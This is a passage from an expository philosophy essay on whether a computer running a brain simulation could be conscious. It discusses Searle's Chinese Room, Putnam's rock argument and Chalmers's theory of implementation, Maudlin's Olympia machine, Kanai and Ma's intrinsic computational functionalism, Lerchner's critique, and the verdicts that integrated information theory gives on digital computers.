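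Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so these figures are educated guesses. The second premise is less certain than the first. Evolution might produce complex behaviour in many places but always with broadly similar chemistry, perhaps because carbon is unusually good at forming complex molecules. If so, there would be no conscious aliens made of very different materials to generalise from.

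The third premise also faces a selection problem. Even if only one sophisticated species in a hundred were conscious, every conscious being would belong to one of those species, so our own consciousness doesn't tell us how widespread consciousness is. Pober and Schwitzgebel can still say that it would be arbitrary for nature to favour our chemistry over others that support equally complex behaviour. That is reasonable, but it assumes that consciousness goes with complex behaviour, which defenders of Flavor Two deny.

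Even if the argument succeeds, it applies much more easily to other forms of life than to computer chips. Aliens that evolved would presumably grow, use energy, repair themselves and reproduce. Seth holds that consciousness requires life, but not our kind of life, so all these aliens could be conscious without contradicting him. A computer running a program is outside the group from which Pober and Schwitzgebel generalise. It didn't evolve, it doesn't maintain itself, and people may have designed it specifically to behave as a conscious being would.

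Writing alone, Schwitzgebel argues that once we admit some flexibility about materials, anyone who draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones has to justify it. Biological naturalists can draw the line at self-maintenance or at real electrical fields, but they would still have to explain why experience depends on the property they choose. Pober and Schwitzgebel call the extension to chips complicated and uncertain, and they disagree about it.

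The argument is also about consciousness in general. Pober and Schwitzgebel complain that critics such as Cao focus too narrowly on humanlike experience and overlook minds that might be very different from ours. Their complaint is fair if the question is whether anything unlike us could be conscious, but a Type-1 simulation needs experience like ours. Cao could be right about human brains and Pober and Schwitzgebel right about aliens, in which case many kinds of beings might be conscious, but only those with our biology would have experiences like ours.

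## Is a simulated brain only a description of a brain?

Searle thought that a computer could not produce a mind by running a model of a brain. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), a lecture for BBC radio, he pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet and a simulation of a warehouse fire doesn't burn anything down. He thought it "quite crazy" to expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes.

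The usual reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 gets 12, and it has really added the numbers. A program that simulates a chess player can really beat you at chess. So it matters whether consciousness is more like adding or more like being wet, and the storm and calculator examples don't settle that.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993), suggests a general way to sort the cases. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that keeps the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Flying isn't one, because you can bring a plane down to the ground without altering how its parts interact. Digestion isn't one either, because if you replaced a stomach's parts with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, they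 wouldn't break down food.

Chalmers accepts that simulating most properties, such as flying and digestion, does not produce them, but he makes an exception for consciousness because of his neuron replacement argument. His answer to the storm objection depends on that argument, so people who resist the argument, as Block and Mogensen do, have little reason to accept his answer.

The blog Conscious Entities (2014) points out that a simulation reproduces only the relevant features of a thing, and which features are relevant depends on what you want. You can work out a route to Paris without moving, but you have to travel to visit it. Since we don't know which features matter for consciousness, we can't assume that they are the kind a computer reproduces, or that they aren't, as Searle does when he compares simulated brains to simulated storms.

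A simulated storm doesn't wet the floor around the computer, but that is poor evidence that the simulation contains no subjects. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that simulated water might still dissolve virtual salt or make a virtual body float. If the simulation contained subjects, the storm might feel wet to them, though this doesn't show that there would be any.

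### The Chinese Room

Searle had an argument behind his analogy. Imagine that you know no Chinese and are locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. The rules tell you which symbols to pass out when people pass others in, and they identify the symbols only by shape. The people outside are asking questions in Chinese, and the rules are so good that your answers are as good as a native speaker's. You still don't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand either, since it has nothing that you lack. He sets the argument out roughly as follows:

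1. Syntax, meaning rules about the shapes of symbols, is not enough for semantics, meaning what the symbols are about.
2. A computer program consists entirely of syntax.
3. Minds have semantic contents. You can think about Kansas City, for example.
4. So no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

A common response is that the whole system, including the rulebook and the baskets, understands Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. Searle answers that the system, like the person, has no way to get from the symbols' shapes to their meanings.

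Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, finds this unconvincing, although he also denies that running a program is enough for consciousness. He imagines a man in a room carrying out a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt. Any toothache the program produced would belong to another subject, whose experiences he needn't share. So the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese isn't evidence that nobody in the room does. We also have no evidence that somebody else does, so the example seems to leave the question open.

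Chalmers objects to the formal argument instead. He accepts that a program is purely syntactic, but argues that a running program is a physical system, in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. An orchestra makes sound even though the score it plays is silent. Likewise, the fact that programs are only syntax doesn't show that a computer running one has only syntax.

This is a good reply to the argument as Searle states it. He can still say that the computer's physical processes are the wrong kind, but then he is relying on his view of the brain's causal powers, and the Chinese Room adds little to that view.

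### Can a rock run a program?

Chalmers's reply assumes there is a fact about which program a physical system is running. Searle made fun of this idea in the same lecture, describing the pen on his desk as a digital computer with a very boring program, "Stay there." He later claimed the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

In 1988 Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, argued for a similar conclusion, that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, like Block's Coke machine.

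A rock warming in the sun never repeats its exact physical condition, so over four seconds it passes through four distinct states, s1 to s4. Suppose a program has two states and two rules: from A go to B, and from B go to A. We can group s1 and s3 as A, and s2 and s4 as B.

| Second | Rock's physical state | Program state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

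The rock has now "run" A, B, A, B. If we had grouped the states differently, it would have run A, A, B, B in the same four seconds. Over a longer period, its states could be grouped to match those of a program for a mind. So if running the right program is enough for a mind, the rock has one. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* argues that, by the same reasoning, your brain would be running the programs of infinitely many minds, and you should have all of them.

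Chalmers repairs this account by requiring much more than a matching sequence. He writes a program's rules in the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a machine in state S, given input I, enters state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the program only if we can match its states, inputs and outputs to the program's so that every rule holds reliably. If the system were in a state matching S and received an input matching I, this would have to cause it to enter a state matching S′ and produce an output matching O′. This applies even to rules for inputs the system never receives.

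Suppose our program also has a button that, when pressed, keeps the program in its current state for a step instead of letting it switch. Nobody pressed it during the rock's four seconds. For the rock to implement this program, something has to count as pressing the button, perhaps a tap with a hammer. If someone had tapped the rock while it was in s1, it would have had to go into another state that counts as A. Our grouping gives us no reason to expect that. Searle's wall has the same problem, since nothing you could do to it works like typing a letter.

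A critic might calculate how the rock would respond to every possible tap and extend the groups to fit. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) concedes that Putnam's argument can be repaired for programs without inputs. His remedy is to consider programs whose states have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, and each value normally corresponds to a separate region of the physical system. With 1,000 parts and 10 possible values for each, there are 10^1000 overall states, and every one has to lead reliably to the right successor. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these conditions at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). He admits that this isn't a proof, since every proton might turn out to have an infinitely rich structure.

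On this definition, a rock implements many simple programs, and a laptop implements several complicated ones at once. Chalmers doesn't consider this a problem as long as very few systems implement a program for a mind. A computer running a brain model seems to meet the definition, because changing the number for one simulated neuron would change the numbers for the neurons it connects to, as the model predicts.

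Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the trace of a program, which is the sequence of states the program went through on one particular run. Chalmers can accept this, since our rock did go through A, B, A, B. But if a rock and a computer go through matching states, and differ only in what they would have done with inputs that never came, Chalmers has the harder problem of explaining why that difference should affect what either of them experiences now.

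### Olympia

Maudlin had already turned this question into an argument against computational functionalism. He names his machine Olympia, after a mechanical doll in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann, and uses her to argue that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** any system that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- **Necessity:** a system can have that experience only if it is performing some non-trivial computation.
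- **Supervenience:** what a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity taking place in it during that period.

Maudlin is careful not to rely on the feeling that water pipes and old beer cans couldn't possibly be in pain. He finds it just as mysterious that neurons can. His argument goes like this:

1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Her memory is a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0. She moves from trough to trough, reading each one and filling or emptying it as her rules require.
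2. Note which troughs she visits on one particular run, and rearrange them so that the run goes straight from left to right. If she visits a trough twice, put a second trough where she needs it and join the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level.
3. Replace Klara with a simple arm that sweeps along the row, filling and emptying the same troughs as she did. The arm takes no notice of what the troughs contain, so it isn't performing any interesting computation. By the necessity claim, it has no toothache.
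4. Now add standby machinery. Each trough gets a float, and a chain runs from the float to a copy of Klara. A block of wood jams the copy's gears in the state Klara was in at that point. If the water level is ever different from what it was on the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and the copy takes over from the arm.
5. The whole machine is Olympia. She would respond correctly to any data, so she is running the toothache program. By the sufficiency claim, she has a toothache when she repeats the original run.
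6. But on that run no float moves, no chain tightens and no copy of Klara starts. The physical activity is the same as it was with the arm alone. By the supervenience claim, Olympia's experience must also be the same as the arm's.
7. So Olympia both has a toothache and doesn't, and at least one of the three claims is false.

Computational functionalists can hardly give up sufficiency, and necessity is important to their view, so they may want to reject supervenience. Maudlin tries to show that this would have implausible consequences. Suppose someone hangs a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, so that the gears would jam again if the wooden blocks came out. The strips touch nothing, but Olympia would no longer respond correctly to different data, so her toothache would have to stop. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. Her toothache would stop the moment they became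 too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing else in the machine had changed.

He also applies the point to brains. Suppose a brain is recorded twice, and exactly the same neurons fire in the same pattern each time. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that played no part in the activity either time. We would surely expect the person to have the same experience both times, but the cut has changed what the brain would have done in other circumstances.

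This is a problem for Chalmers's repair. He needs the requirement about inputs that never arrived, because without it the rock counts as running every program. But if unused machinery makes no difference to experience, a system can go from failing the requirement to meeting it with no change in what it feels, so meeting the requirement can't be what produces the toothache.

Two replies try to defend computational functionalism by defining computation more carefully. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. This might allow a functionalist to say that Klara and Olympia get the same results by different computations, and that only Klara's produce a toothache. Klein (2008) argues in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* that computing depends entirely on changes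 in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A glass is fragile because of how it is made, not because of some separate device that would smash it if you dropped it. Similarly, the dispositions that matter for computing might have to belong to the working parts, so that a copy of Klara at the end of a slack chain contributes nothing to the computation.

Both replies require giving up the idea that anything with the right dispositions is conscious, however it comes to have them. This is a real concession, but it does little to weaken the case for conscious simulated brains. Maudlin says his argument leaves open whether silicon or hydraulic brains are conscious, since their parts would still act on one another as neurons do. Olympia's arm has no such parts. In an ordinary brain simulation, the computer uses the value for one neuron to calculate the value for the next, so the simulation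 isn't an Olympia. Maudlin has a strong case against the claim that a program alone is enough for consciousness, but not against the claim that a brain's pattern of active causes is enough.

### Replaying a recorded brain

Suppose a computer simulates one minute of a person's toothache and saves the value of every simulated neuron at every step. The next day it copies the saved values back into the same memory locations, in the same order and at the same speed, without calculating anything. Even if the simulation produced a toothache, does the replay produce another?

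The replay doesn't implement the brain model by Chalmers's definition, because changing the value for neuron A halfway through wouldn't change the saved values for neuron B that come later. Maudlin takes a similar view of an example by Arnold Zuboff, in which someone cuts the connections between neurons and fits each neuron with an "impulse cartridge" that makes it fire whenever it would have fired with the connections intact. B would now fire even if A didn't, so Maudlin denies that the brain's pattern of activity survives in the relevant sense.

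Denying that the replay is conscious is fairly easy and doesn't require claiming that idle machinery matters, because the computer is doing something different. On the first day it worked out B's value from A's, and on the second it read both from a disk.

But we can build an electronic Olympia by adding a standby program that checks each value and input against the recording and starts a full simulation if it finds a difference, which it never does. The combined system would respond correctly to any change, so according to a theory based only on what a system would do, it is running the brain model. Deleting the standby simulation would then make the toothache disappear, even though the computer never used it. This is very hard to believe, and suggests that the theory must also require real causal connections between the neurons' values.

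People who accept that requirement still face a puzzle. The computer could switch from the live simulation to the replay one neuron at a time, looking up the first neuron's values while calculating all the others, then looking up two, and so on. The simulated person would say the same things throughout. At some point the toothache would have to fade or suddenly stop, which is what Chalmers finds implausible when chips replace neurons. He can reply that a half-replayed person, unlike someone whose neurons are replaced by chips, is no longer reasoning normally. Half of their "judgments" are read from a disk, so it is less surprising if they are wrong. That seems a reasonable answer, but it means that even by Chalmers's own standards, a person's unchanged reports are sometimes no guide to their experience.

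### When are a computer's states its own?

Kanai and Ma try to say exactly what a simulation needs if it is to share a brain's organisation. They distinguish four relations between a physical system and the thing it resembles:

- **External simulation:** an observer interprets the system's states as standing for the states of something else, as meteorologists do with a climate model.
- **Implementation:** the system's states correspond to those of a computation and change as the computation requires, across a range of inputs and not only on one run.
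- **Intrinsic realisation:** the system implements the computation, and the states that match it are real, causally effective divisions in the system, not groups that an observer chose.
- **Duplication:** the system also copies the relevant physical make-up of the original.

They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. External simulation isn't enough, because it depends on what observers have in mind, and duplicating the brain isn't necessary. A computer can be both an external simulation of a brain and an intrinsic realisation of the brain's organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

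The account needs a way to identify states without relying on anyone's labels. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma proposed identifying a state by everything the system might do next:

x ∼ y if and only if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w in I*

Here x and y are states of the system, I* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs, and b_x(w) is the output the system gives after starting in state x and receiving the sequence w. Under the formula, two states count as the same if every sequence of inputs would lead to the same output from both. For example, a Coke machine that has received one nickel might be holding it in either of two compartments. If every later sequence of coins gives the same result in both cases, the machine is in the same functional state either way.

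Once we have decided what counts as an input and an output, this definition leaves nothing for the observer to decide. But it also can't distinguish a brain from an enormous lookup table that stores the brain's output for every possible history of inputs. The table behaves exactly as the brain would, but it gets each output by finding it in a list. A theory on which consciousness depends on how the brain works inside should be able to treat the two differently.

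Kanai and Ma therefore add the internal mechanisms to their definition. Two states are now the same only if they would respond alike to every relevant intervention inside the system, wherever in the system we measure the response. Their example has two registers, x and y, each holding a 0 or a 1, and an input u. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value if u is 0 or the opposite value if u is 1. The output is x's value.

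If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input stays at 0, the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, alternating like the states of our rock. If someone sets y to 0 at the start, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0. A lookup table contains only a list of outputs, so it has no y to set, and a recording of 0, 1, 0, 1 would continue unchanged. A computer that updates two memory cells by these rules would respond correctly to the change, so it realises the same organisation. Kanai and Ma don't claim that anything this simple is conscious.

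They deal with Olympia by requiring that the parts responsible for what a system would do in other circumstances also help to produce what it is doing now. The computer reads and rewrites y at every step, whereas Klara's copies do nothing. This requirement excludes both Maudlin's clockwork and our standby program.

But it isn't clear that the formal definition supports this verdict. Kanai and Ma argue that idle parts fail their condition that interventions should produce systematic changes. Yet altering the water in one of Olympia's troughs does produce a systematic change, because the float rises and a copy of Klara takes over. The ban on idle parts looks more like an extra rule, which they adopt because Maudlin's supervenience claim is plausible. They also need to say more about what counts as idle. Many neurons stay silent during a toothache, and it would be odd if none of them belonged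 to the brain's organisation at the time.

Kanai and Ma's main result assumes that a given property of experience, such as being a toothache, depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation. If so, a machine with the same intrinsic organisation as a brain shares that property, and if the brain has a toothache, so does the machine. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions.

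They add a version for imperfect copies, since no machine will match a brain exactly. If a change in organisation always changes experience by at most L times as much, then a machine whose organisation is within ε of the brain's has an experience within Lε of the brain's. This assumes that experience has no tipping points, where a tiny change in organisation has a drastic effect, and nobody knows whether that is true.

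None of this proves that a simulated brain would be conscious. Biological naturalists deny that experience depends only on organisation of this kind, and supporters of integrated information theory deny that an ordinary computer has the right organisation. Kanai and Ma defend neither assumption, and they say that present computers may not realise a brain's organisation. Their mathematics also covers only systems with finitely many states that change in separate, fully determined steps, while brains are noisy and change continuously.

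Kanai and Ma claim that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the structure it lacks. This is a fair demand to make of someone who only points out that simulated storms are dry. But Seth and Godfrey-Smith have already met it by pointing to self-maintenance and electrical oscillations. The demand therefore leaves both sides with something to prove. Seth and Godfrey-Smith still have to show that these features matter to experience, and people who believe in conscious simulations have to show that they don't.

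### Does computation need an interpreter?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) rejects the idea that computers contain computations of their own. He argues that physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, so somebody has to decide which ranges count as a 0 and which as a 1. He calls this alphabetising, and thinks only a conscious agent can do it. Computation would then depend on consciousness, so it couldn't produce consciousness. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views.

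In one of his examples, reported in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), a single record of changing voltages could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same music backwards and upside down, or a series of stock prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct.

Lerchner thinks giving the computer a body wouldn't help. A robot's camera turns light into voltages, and a converter calibrated by engineers turns the voltages into numbers. The program deals only with the numbers. Searle had made much the same point by imagining himself inside a robot's skull, shuffling symbols without knowing that some came from a camera and others moved the robot's legs.

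Lerchner isn't a biological naturalist. *The Abstraction Fallacy* allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its "specific physical constitution", but never because of its program.

Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner confuses how we label a circuit's states with what those states cause. Calling a voltage "1" is an interpretation that depends on us. Whether that voltage opens a gate in a transistor, and so changes what the circuit does next, is a fact about the circuit. In their words, "The labelling does not make the gate switch." They agree with Lerchner that any theory that ties consciousness to the labels must fail.

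This seems right. Suppose a computer opens the gates of a dam whenever the water gets too high. It would go on doing so even if nobody were left alive to interpret it. The Beethoven example is less troubling than it looks, because it concerns one fixed record of voltages and so resembles Putnam's rock. Most of the fanciful readings don't correctly predict how the circuit would respond to different inputs.

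In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner against replies of this kind. They argue that even if we treat computation as a matter of physical mechanisms, someone still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends, and how to match the mechanism to the model, because the physical facts don't determine these choices. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists have to choose, but they think experiments can show that a choice was a bad one. If we divide up a circuit wrongly, our predictions about what happens when we interfere with it will fail. Biologists also had to choose how to divide the body into organs, but hearts pumped blood before anyone made that choice.

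Bishop and Nasuto have a better point when several ways of dividing up a system all give good predictions. Kanai and Ma concede that a computer's states may form real, causally effective groups at more than one scale, and that they have no rule for choosing the scale that matters to consciousness. They are willing to accept that a system might be conscious at several scales at once. If so, one run of a brain simulation might involve more than one experience, which would make it hard to say how many simulated subjects there were. Kanai and Ma's conditional theorem still holds because it applies to whatever scale we pick, but it doesn't determine which organisation a simulation has to copy.

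The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* draws a related contrast. It argues that computation is fuzzy, because it belongs to our map of a system, while consciousness is not fuzzy. Mogensen's case for borderline consciousness is a good reason to doubt the claim about consciousness.

Lerchner could answer the dam example by saying that the computer's response to the water is physics, not computation. Ma and Kanai allow for this, and say that readers who reserve the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets may regard theirs as a different view. But then much of the disagreement is about what to call "computation". A computer running a brain model has a causal organisation whatever we call it. Observers are needed to call something a "1", but that doesn't show that this organisation couldn't produce experience, so Lerchner needs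 a separate reason to think it couldn't.

Bishop and Nasuto do offer a reason, which is that consciousness depends on self-organising physical processes rooted in metabolism. Like Seth's proposal, theirs lacks evidence that metabolism is necessary for experience.

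## Does a computer lack the causal structure that consciousness needs?

Someone can accept that consciousness doesn't need living tissue but still deny that a simulated brain is conscious, on the grounds that the causal organisation of the computer running it is too unlike a brain's. The best-developed view of this kind is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory ties consciousness to properties that are "neither computational nor distinctively biological".

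### From experience to causes and effects

Most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and look for whatever produces experience. Tononi starts with features he thinks every possible experience has, and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. In their example, you wake from dreamless sleep and see a white wall, your bed and your body. They take it as certain that this experience exists, and add five axioms about it:

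- It exists for you, not for something else (intrinsicality).
- It is this particular experience and not another one (information).
- It is a single whole, so you don't see the left side of the room separately from the right (integration).
- It has definite limits, and includes the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head (exclusion).
- It has a structure, in which the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

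Each axiom has a physical counterpart. The key idea is cause–effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious system must, as a whole, have this power over itself, and it must have a definite boundary.

Some of the axioms are less secure than others. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, think exclusion is a reasonable assumption but not something introspection makes obvious. The step from axioms to physics is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", not a proof. Someone might agree that every experience is unified, but think that a physical system could produce one without being unified in the same way.

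### What a cut destroys

Researchers measure how unified a system is by calculating how much information it would lose if they divided it. They begin with a table of the probabilities that the system will move from each state to every other. Then they divide its parts into groups, replace the signals between the groups with noise, and calculate how much less they can infer about the system's past and future from its present state. They look for the division that destroys the least information, and the amount it destroys is φ (phi), the system's integrated information.

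In a system of two units, A and B, each unit can be 1 or 0 and copies the other's previous value at every step. If A is now 1 and B is 0, then at the next step A will certainly be 0 and B will be 1. Cutting the link from A to B, so that B receives a random value, lowers the probability of the correct next state from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Cutting the link from B to A loses the same amount, and cutting both loses more. The pair is integrated because every cut lowers this probability.

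In a one-way chain, A affects B but B doesn't affect A. Cutting the links from B to A changes nothing, because there are none, so φ is zero. (The full formula also covers past states and adjusts for the size of the cut, but the contrast is the same.) Longer networks in which signals only travel forward also have a φ of zero, so Tononi and Koch (2014) deny in *Consciousness* that feed-forward networks are conscious.

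Many overlapping sets of parts may have some integration. By the exclusion axiom, only the set with the highest φ, called a complex, is conscious. Tononi and Koch also deny that a group of people is conscious, presumably because each person's brain is far more integrated than the group. On this view, Block's nation of people with radios has no experience beyond those of its individual citizens.

The theory also covers what an experience is like. Once researchers have found a complex, they work out how every subset of its parts affects the others. According to the theory, the resulting structure is the experience. Adding up the integrated information in this structure gives a second number, capital Φ, which is supposed to measure the quantity of consciousness.

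### A computer that simulates four units exactly

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it. The small system has four on–off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer, designed on paper, is also made of on–off units and keeps its program in memory, as ordinary computers do.

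Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works. Its data registers hold the current values of the four simulated units, and its program registers hold a table of what the units should do next. A component called a multiplexer uses the current values to look up the next ones. These wait in a buffer until a clock allows the data registers to change. The computer and the original go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run, but they look very different when researchers calculate their integrated information:

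| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φ of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The clock helps explain how the φ of a whole computer can be zero. It controls when the registers change, but it normally keeps running whatever they hold, so it is like A in the one-way chain. We can cut the links from the registers to the clock without losing anything. The rest of the machine sends its signals through a few shared bottlenecks, so only small groups of units are closely bound together. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch expect real computers to score very low for a similar reason, because what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny part of the rest of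 the machine.

To test whether the program mattered, Findlay and colleagues simulated another set of four units, which followed a rule called Rule 110 and had a very different cause–effect structure from P, Q, R and S. The computer needed a new table in its program registers but no new wiring, and it still broke up into much the same simple complexes. Marshall and colleagues argue that a computer with this design could be any size and simulate anything without becoming more integrated.

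According to Marshall and colleagues, the computer doesn't reproduce the original's structure at any larger scale either. If we look only at the four data registers, and check them once every eight updates, they behave exactly like P, Q, R and S. The theory allows larger units and slower time steps, and it requires researchers to use whichever scale gives the most integration. But a larger unit counts only if it has integrated cause–effect power of its own. The four registers rely on the same multiplexer and program, so it is hard to divide the machine into four units that each meet this requirement.

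The result therefore depends heavily on a rule about what counts as a unit. The theory adopts this rule on the grounds that an integrated whole shouldn't be made of parts that lack integration themselves. That makes sense within the theory, but it gives people who don't accept the theory little reason to ignore the fact that changing one register changes the others as it should.

### What follows for a simulated brain

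Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. Findlay and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that a computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experience, "possibly even" by simulating our neurons. Their caution is sensible, since the machine they analysed had only 117 units.

If they are right, a computer simulating your brain at a basketball game would not see the players' uniforms. It might contain a huge number of tiny complexes, each with a trace of experience, but none of them would be the simulated person. Barrett and colleagues say the theory implies that such traces, or something like them, fill all of space, so a computer would not be special for containing them.

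Integrated information theory in its present form rejects the idea that software can produce consciousness, and Tononi and Koch had already said so in 2014. Readers of Dainton could easily get the opposite impression, because in *Natural evil* he describes Chalmers's non-reductive functionalism and then says that Tononi has been developing "this sort of approach". Both views do tie experience to organisation rather than to a particular material.

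Chalmers and Tononi could agree that anything with a brain's causal organisation would have its experiences. They disagree about whether a computer running a brain model has that organisation. Chalmers thinks it does if changing the value for one simulated neuron leads to the right changes in the others. Tononi thinks the physical route between them also matters, and in an ordinary computer each change has to go through a processor that all the simulated neurons share.

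Differently built hardware might have the causal structure that consciousness needs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Neuromorphic computers, which use many neuron-like components working in parallel, are the obvious candidates, but nobody has shown that any of them qualifies. Marshall and colleagues propose to find out by having a model of one simulate a small target system. They say the neuromorphic computer could have almost no integration, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it. The calculation will be harder than it was for the ordinary computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts.

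This matters for Type-1 simulations, because Dainton's definition requires only programmable machines. If engineers could set the physical connections in neuromorphic hardware to match any brain, they might be able to produce streams of consciousness to order and use an ordinary computer to generate the virtual surroundings. But each subject would need its own hardware, so engineers could not add subjects just by running more copies of a program.

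The theory also has a strange consequence for Joe, the man whose neurons surgeons replace with chips. A chip that worked as a single integrated unit might be able to take a neuron's place in a complex, while a chip containing a tiny conventional computer might not. Joe would behave the same way with either kind, so his experience could fade while he went on praising the bright uniforms. Chalmers finds this outcome very implausible, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* also uses gradual neuron replacement to criticise Tononi and Koch's claim about simulated brains.

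### A twin without feedback

The unfolding argument is a more general objection to theories that separate experience from behaviour in this way. Suppose our two units that copy each other start with A at 1 and B at 0. Over four steps, A will show 1, 0, 1, 0. We could get the same display from eight units arranged in four pairs, with each unit after the first pair copying the opposite unit in the previous pair and nothing feeding back. Only the first system is integrated. In the same way, any network with feedback has a feed-forward equivalent that matches its behaviour over a given period, although a brain's equivalent would be enormous.

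The argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
2. Any network with feedback has a feed-forward twin that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. According to integrated information theory, the network may be conscious but its twin can't be.
4. The twin would give the same reports as the network in every experiment.
5. So no experiment of this kind could show that the theory is right about the difference between them. If we trust the twin's reports, the theory is false. If we don't, it is unclear why we should trust the reports that people use to support the theory.

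*What we are is more than what we do* replies that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so a system's function alone can't settle whether it is conscious. Marshall and colleagues want to test the theory in healthy adults, the only case where they think we can be certain of consciousness, and then extend it to other systems. They add that evolution may have linked integration with intelligent behaviour in humans.

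This is a fair answer to the worry about trusting human reports. Someone could build a fuel gauge that always reads full, but that is no reason to distrust the one in your car. The argument also applies to many other views. Anyone who denies that a giant lookup table is conscious draws a distinction that no behavioural test can confirm. This includes functionalists such as Kanai and Ma, who require the right internal mechanisms.

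However, the reply doesn't justify extending the theory to computers. Every human brain has a lot of feedback and also behaves like a human brain, so we can't learn from tests on people which of these matters when a machine has only one.

### Conscious grids

In *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory makes consciousness too easy to produce. His example was a simple circuit for Reed–Solomon decoding, a method of correcting errors in stored or transmitted data. The theory seemed to imply that a large enough circuit of this kind would be far more conscious than we are. Simple grids of logic gates raise the same problem.

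Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, in which he accepted that a grid could be conscious. Work by Tononi's group gives this some support. Barrett and colleagues explain that only connected patches of a grid contribute to its cause–effect structure, because they, unlike sets of units with a gap, can't be divided in two without cutting a link. These patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions you can pick out on a blank wall. Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement because no other major theory has explained why space feels extended.

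They also suggest that supporters don't have to treat Φ as a single scale of how conscious something is, in which case a grid with a very high Φ need not have a mind superior to ours.

The theory's explanation of space shows at most that grids of neurons could give conscious brains their sense of space, not that a grid by itself has any experience. The theory also implies that a big enough sheet of logic gates would have a rich experience of empty space, while a simulated person who could describe their surroundings would have almost no experience. This doesn't refute the theory, because our intuitions about which physical things are conscious are poor evidence. But both conclusions come from the same way of measuring integration, so anyone who relies on the theory to dismiss simulated subjects should be prepared to accept that a grid of logic gates could be conscious.

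### What have experiments tested?

The theory does explain some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem essential for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to its circuits, which work in separate modules and mostly send signals forward. During some seizures, large areas of the brain fire in synchrony and the person loses consciousness, which they explain by the small number of states the brain can then be in. The theory also inspired the complexity index that doctors can use with unresponsive patients.

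Barrett and colleagues point out that the index's success is also consistent with weaker theories. They distinguish strong integrated information theory, which identifies experience with these mathematical structures everywhere, from a weak version, which is only a search for useful links between integration and consciousness in particular situations. Only the strong version has the implications for computers described above, and the clinical evidence doesn't favour it over the weak one.

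No one has calculated Φ for a real physical system. The 117-unit computer is a mathematical model with separate parts, not a physical machine. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for a real physical system, and that researchers have so far computed only stand-ins for the theory's quantities. They think the theory would need reformulating in terms of continuous fields to fit modern physics. If so, someone would have to work out again what it implies about computers.

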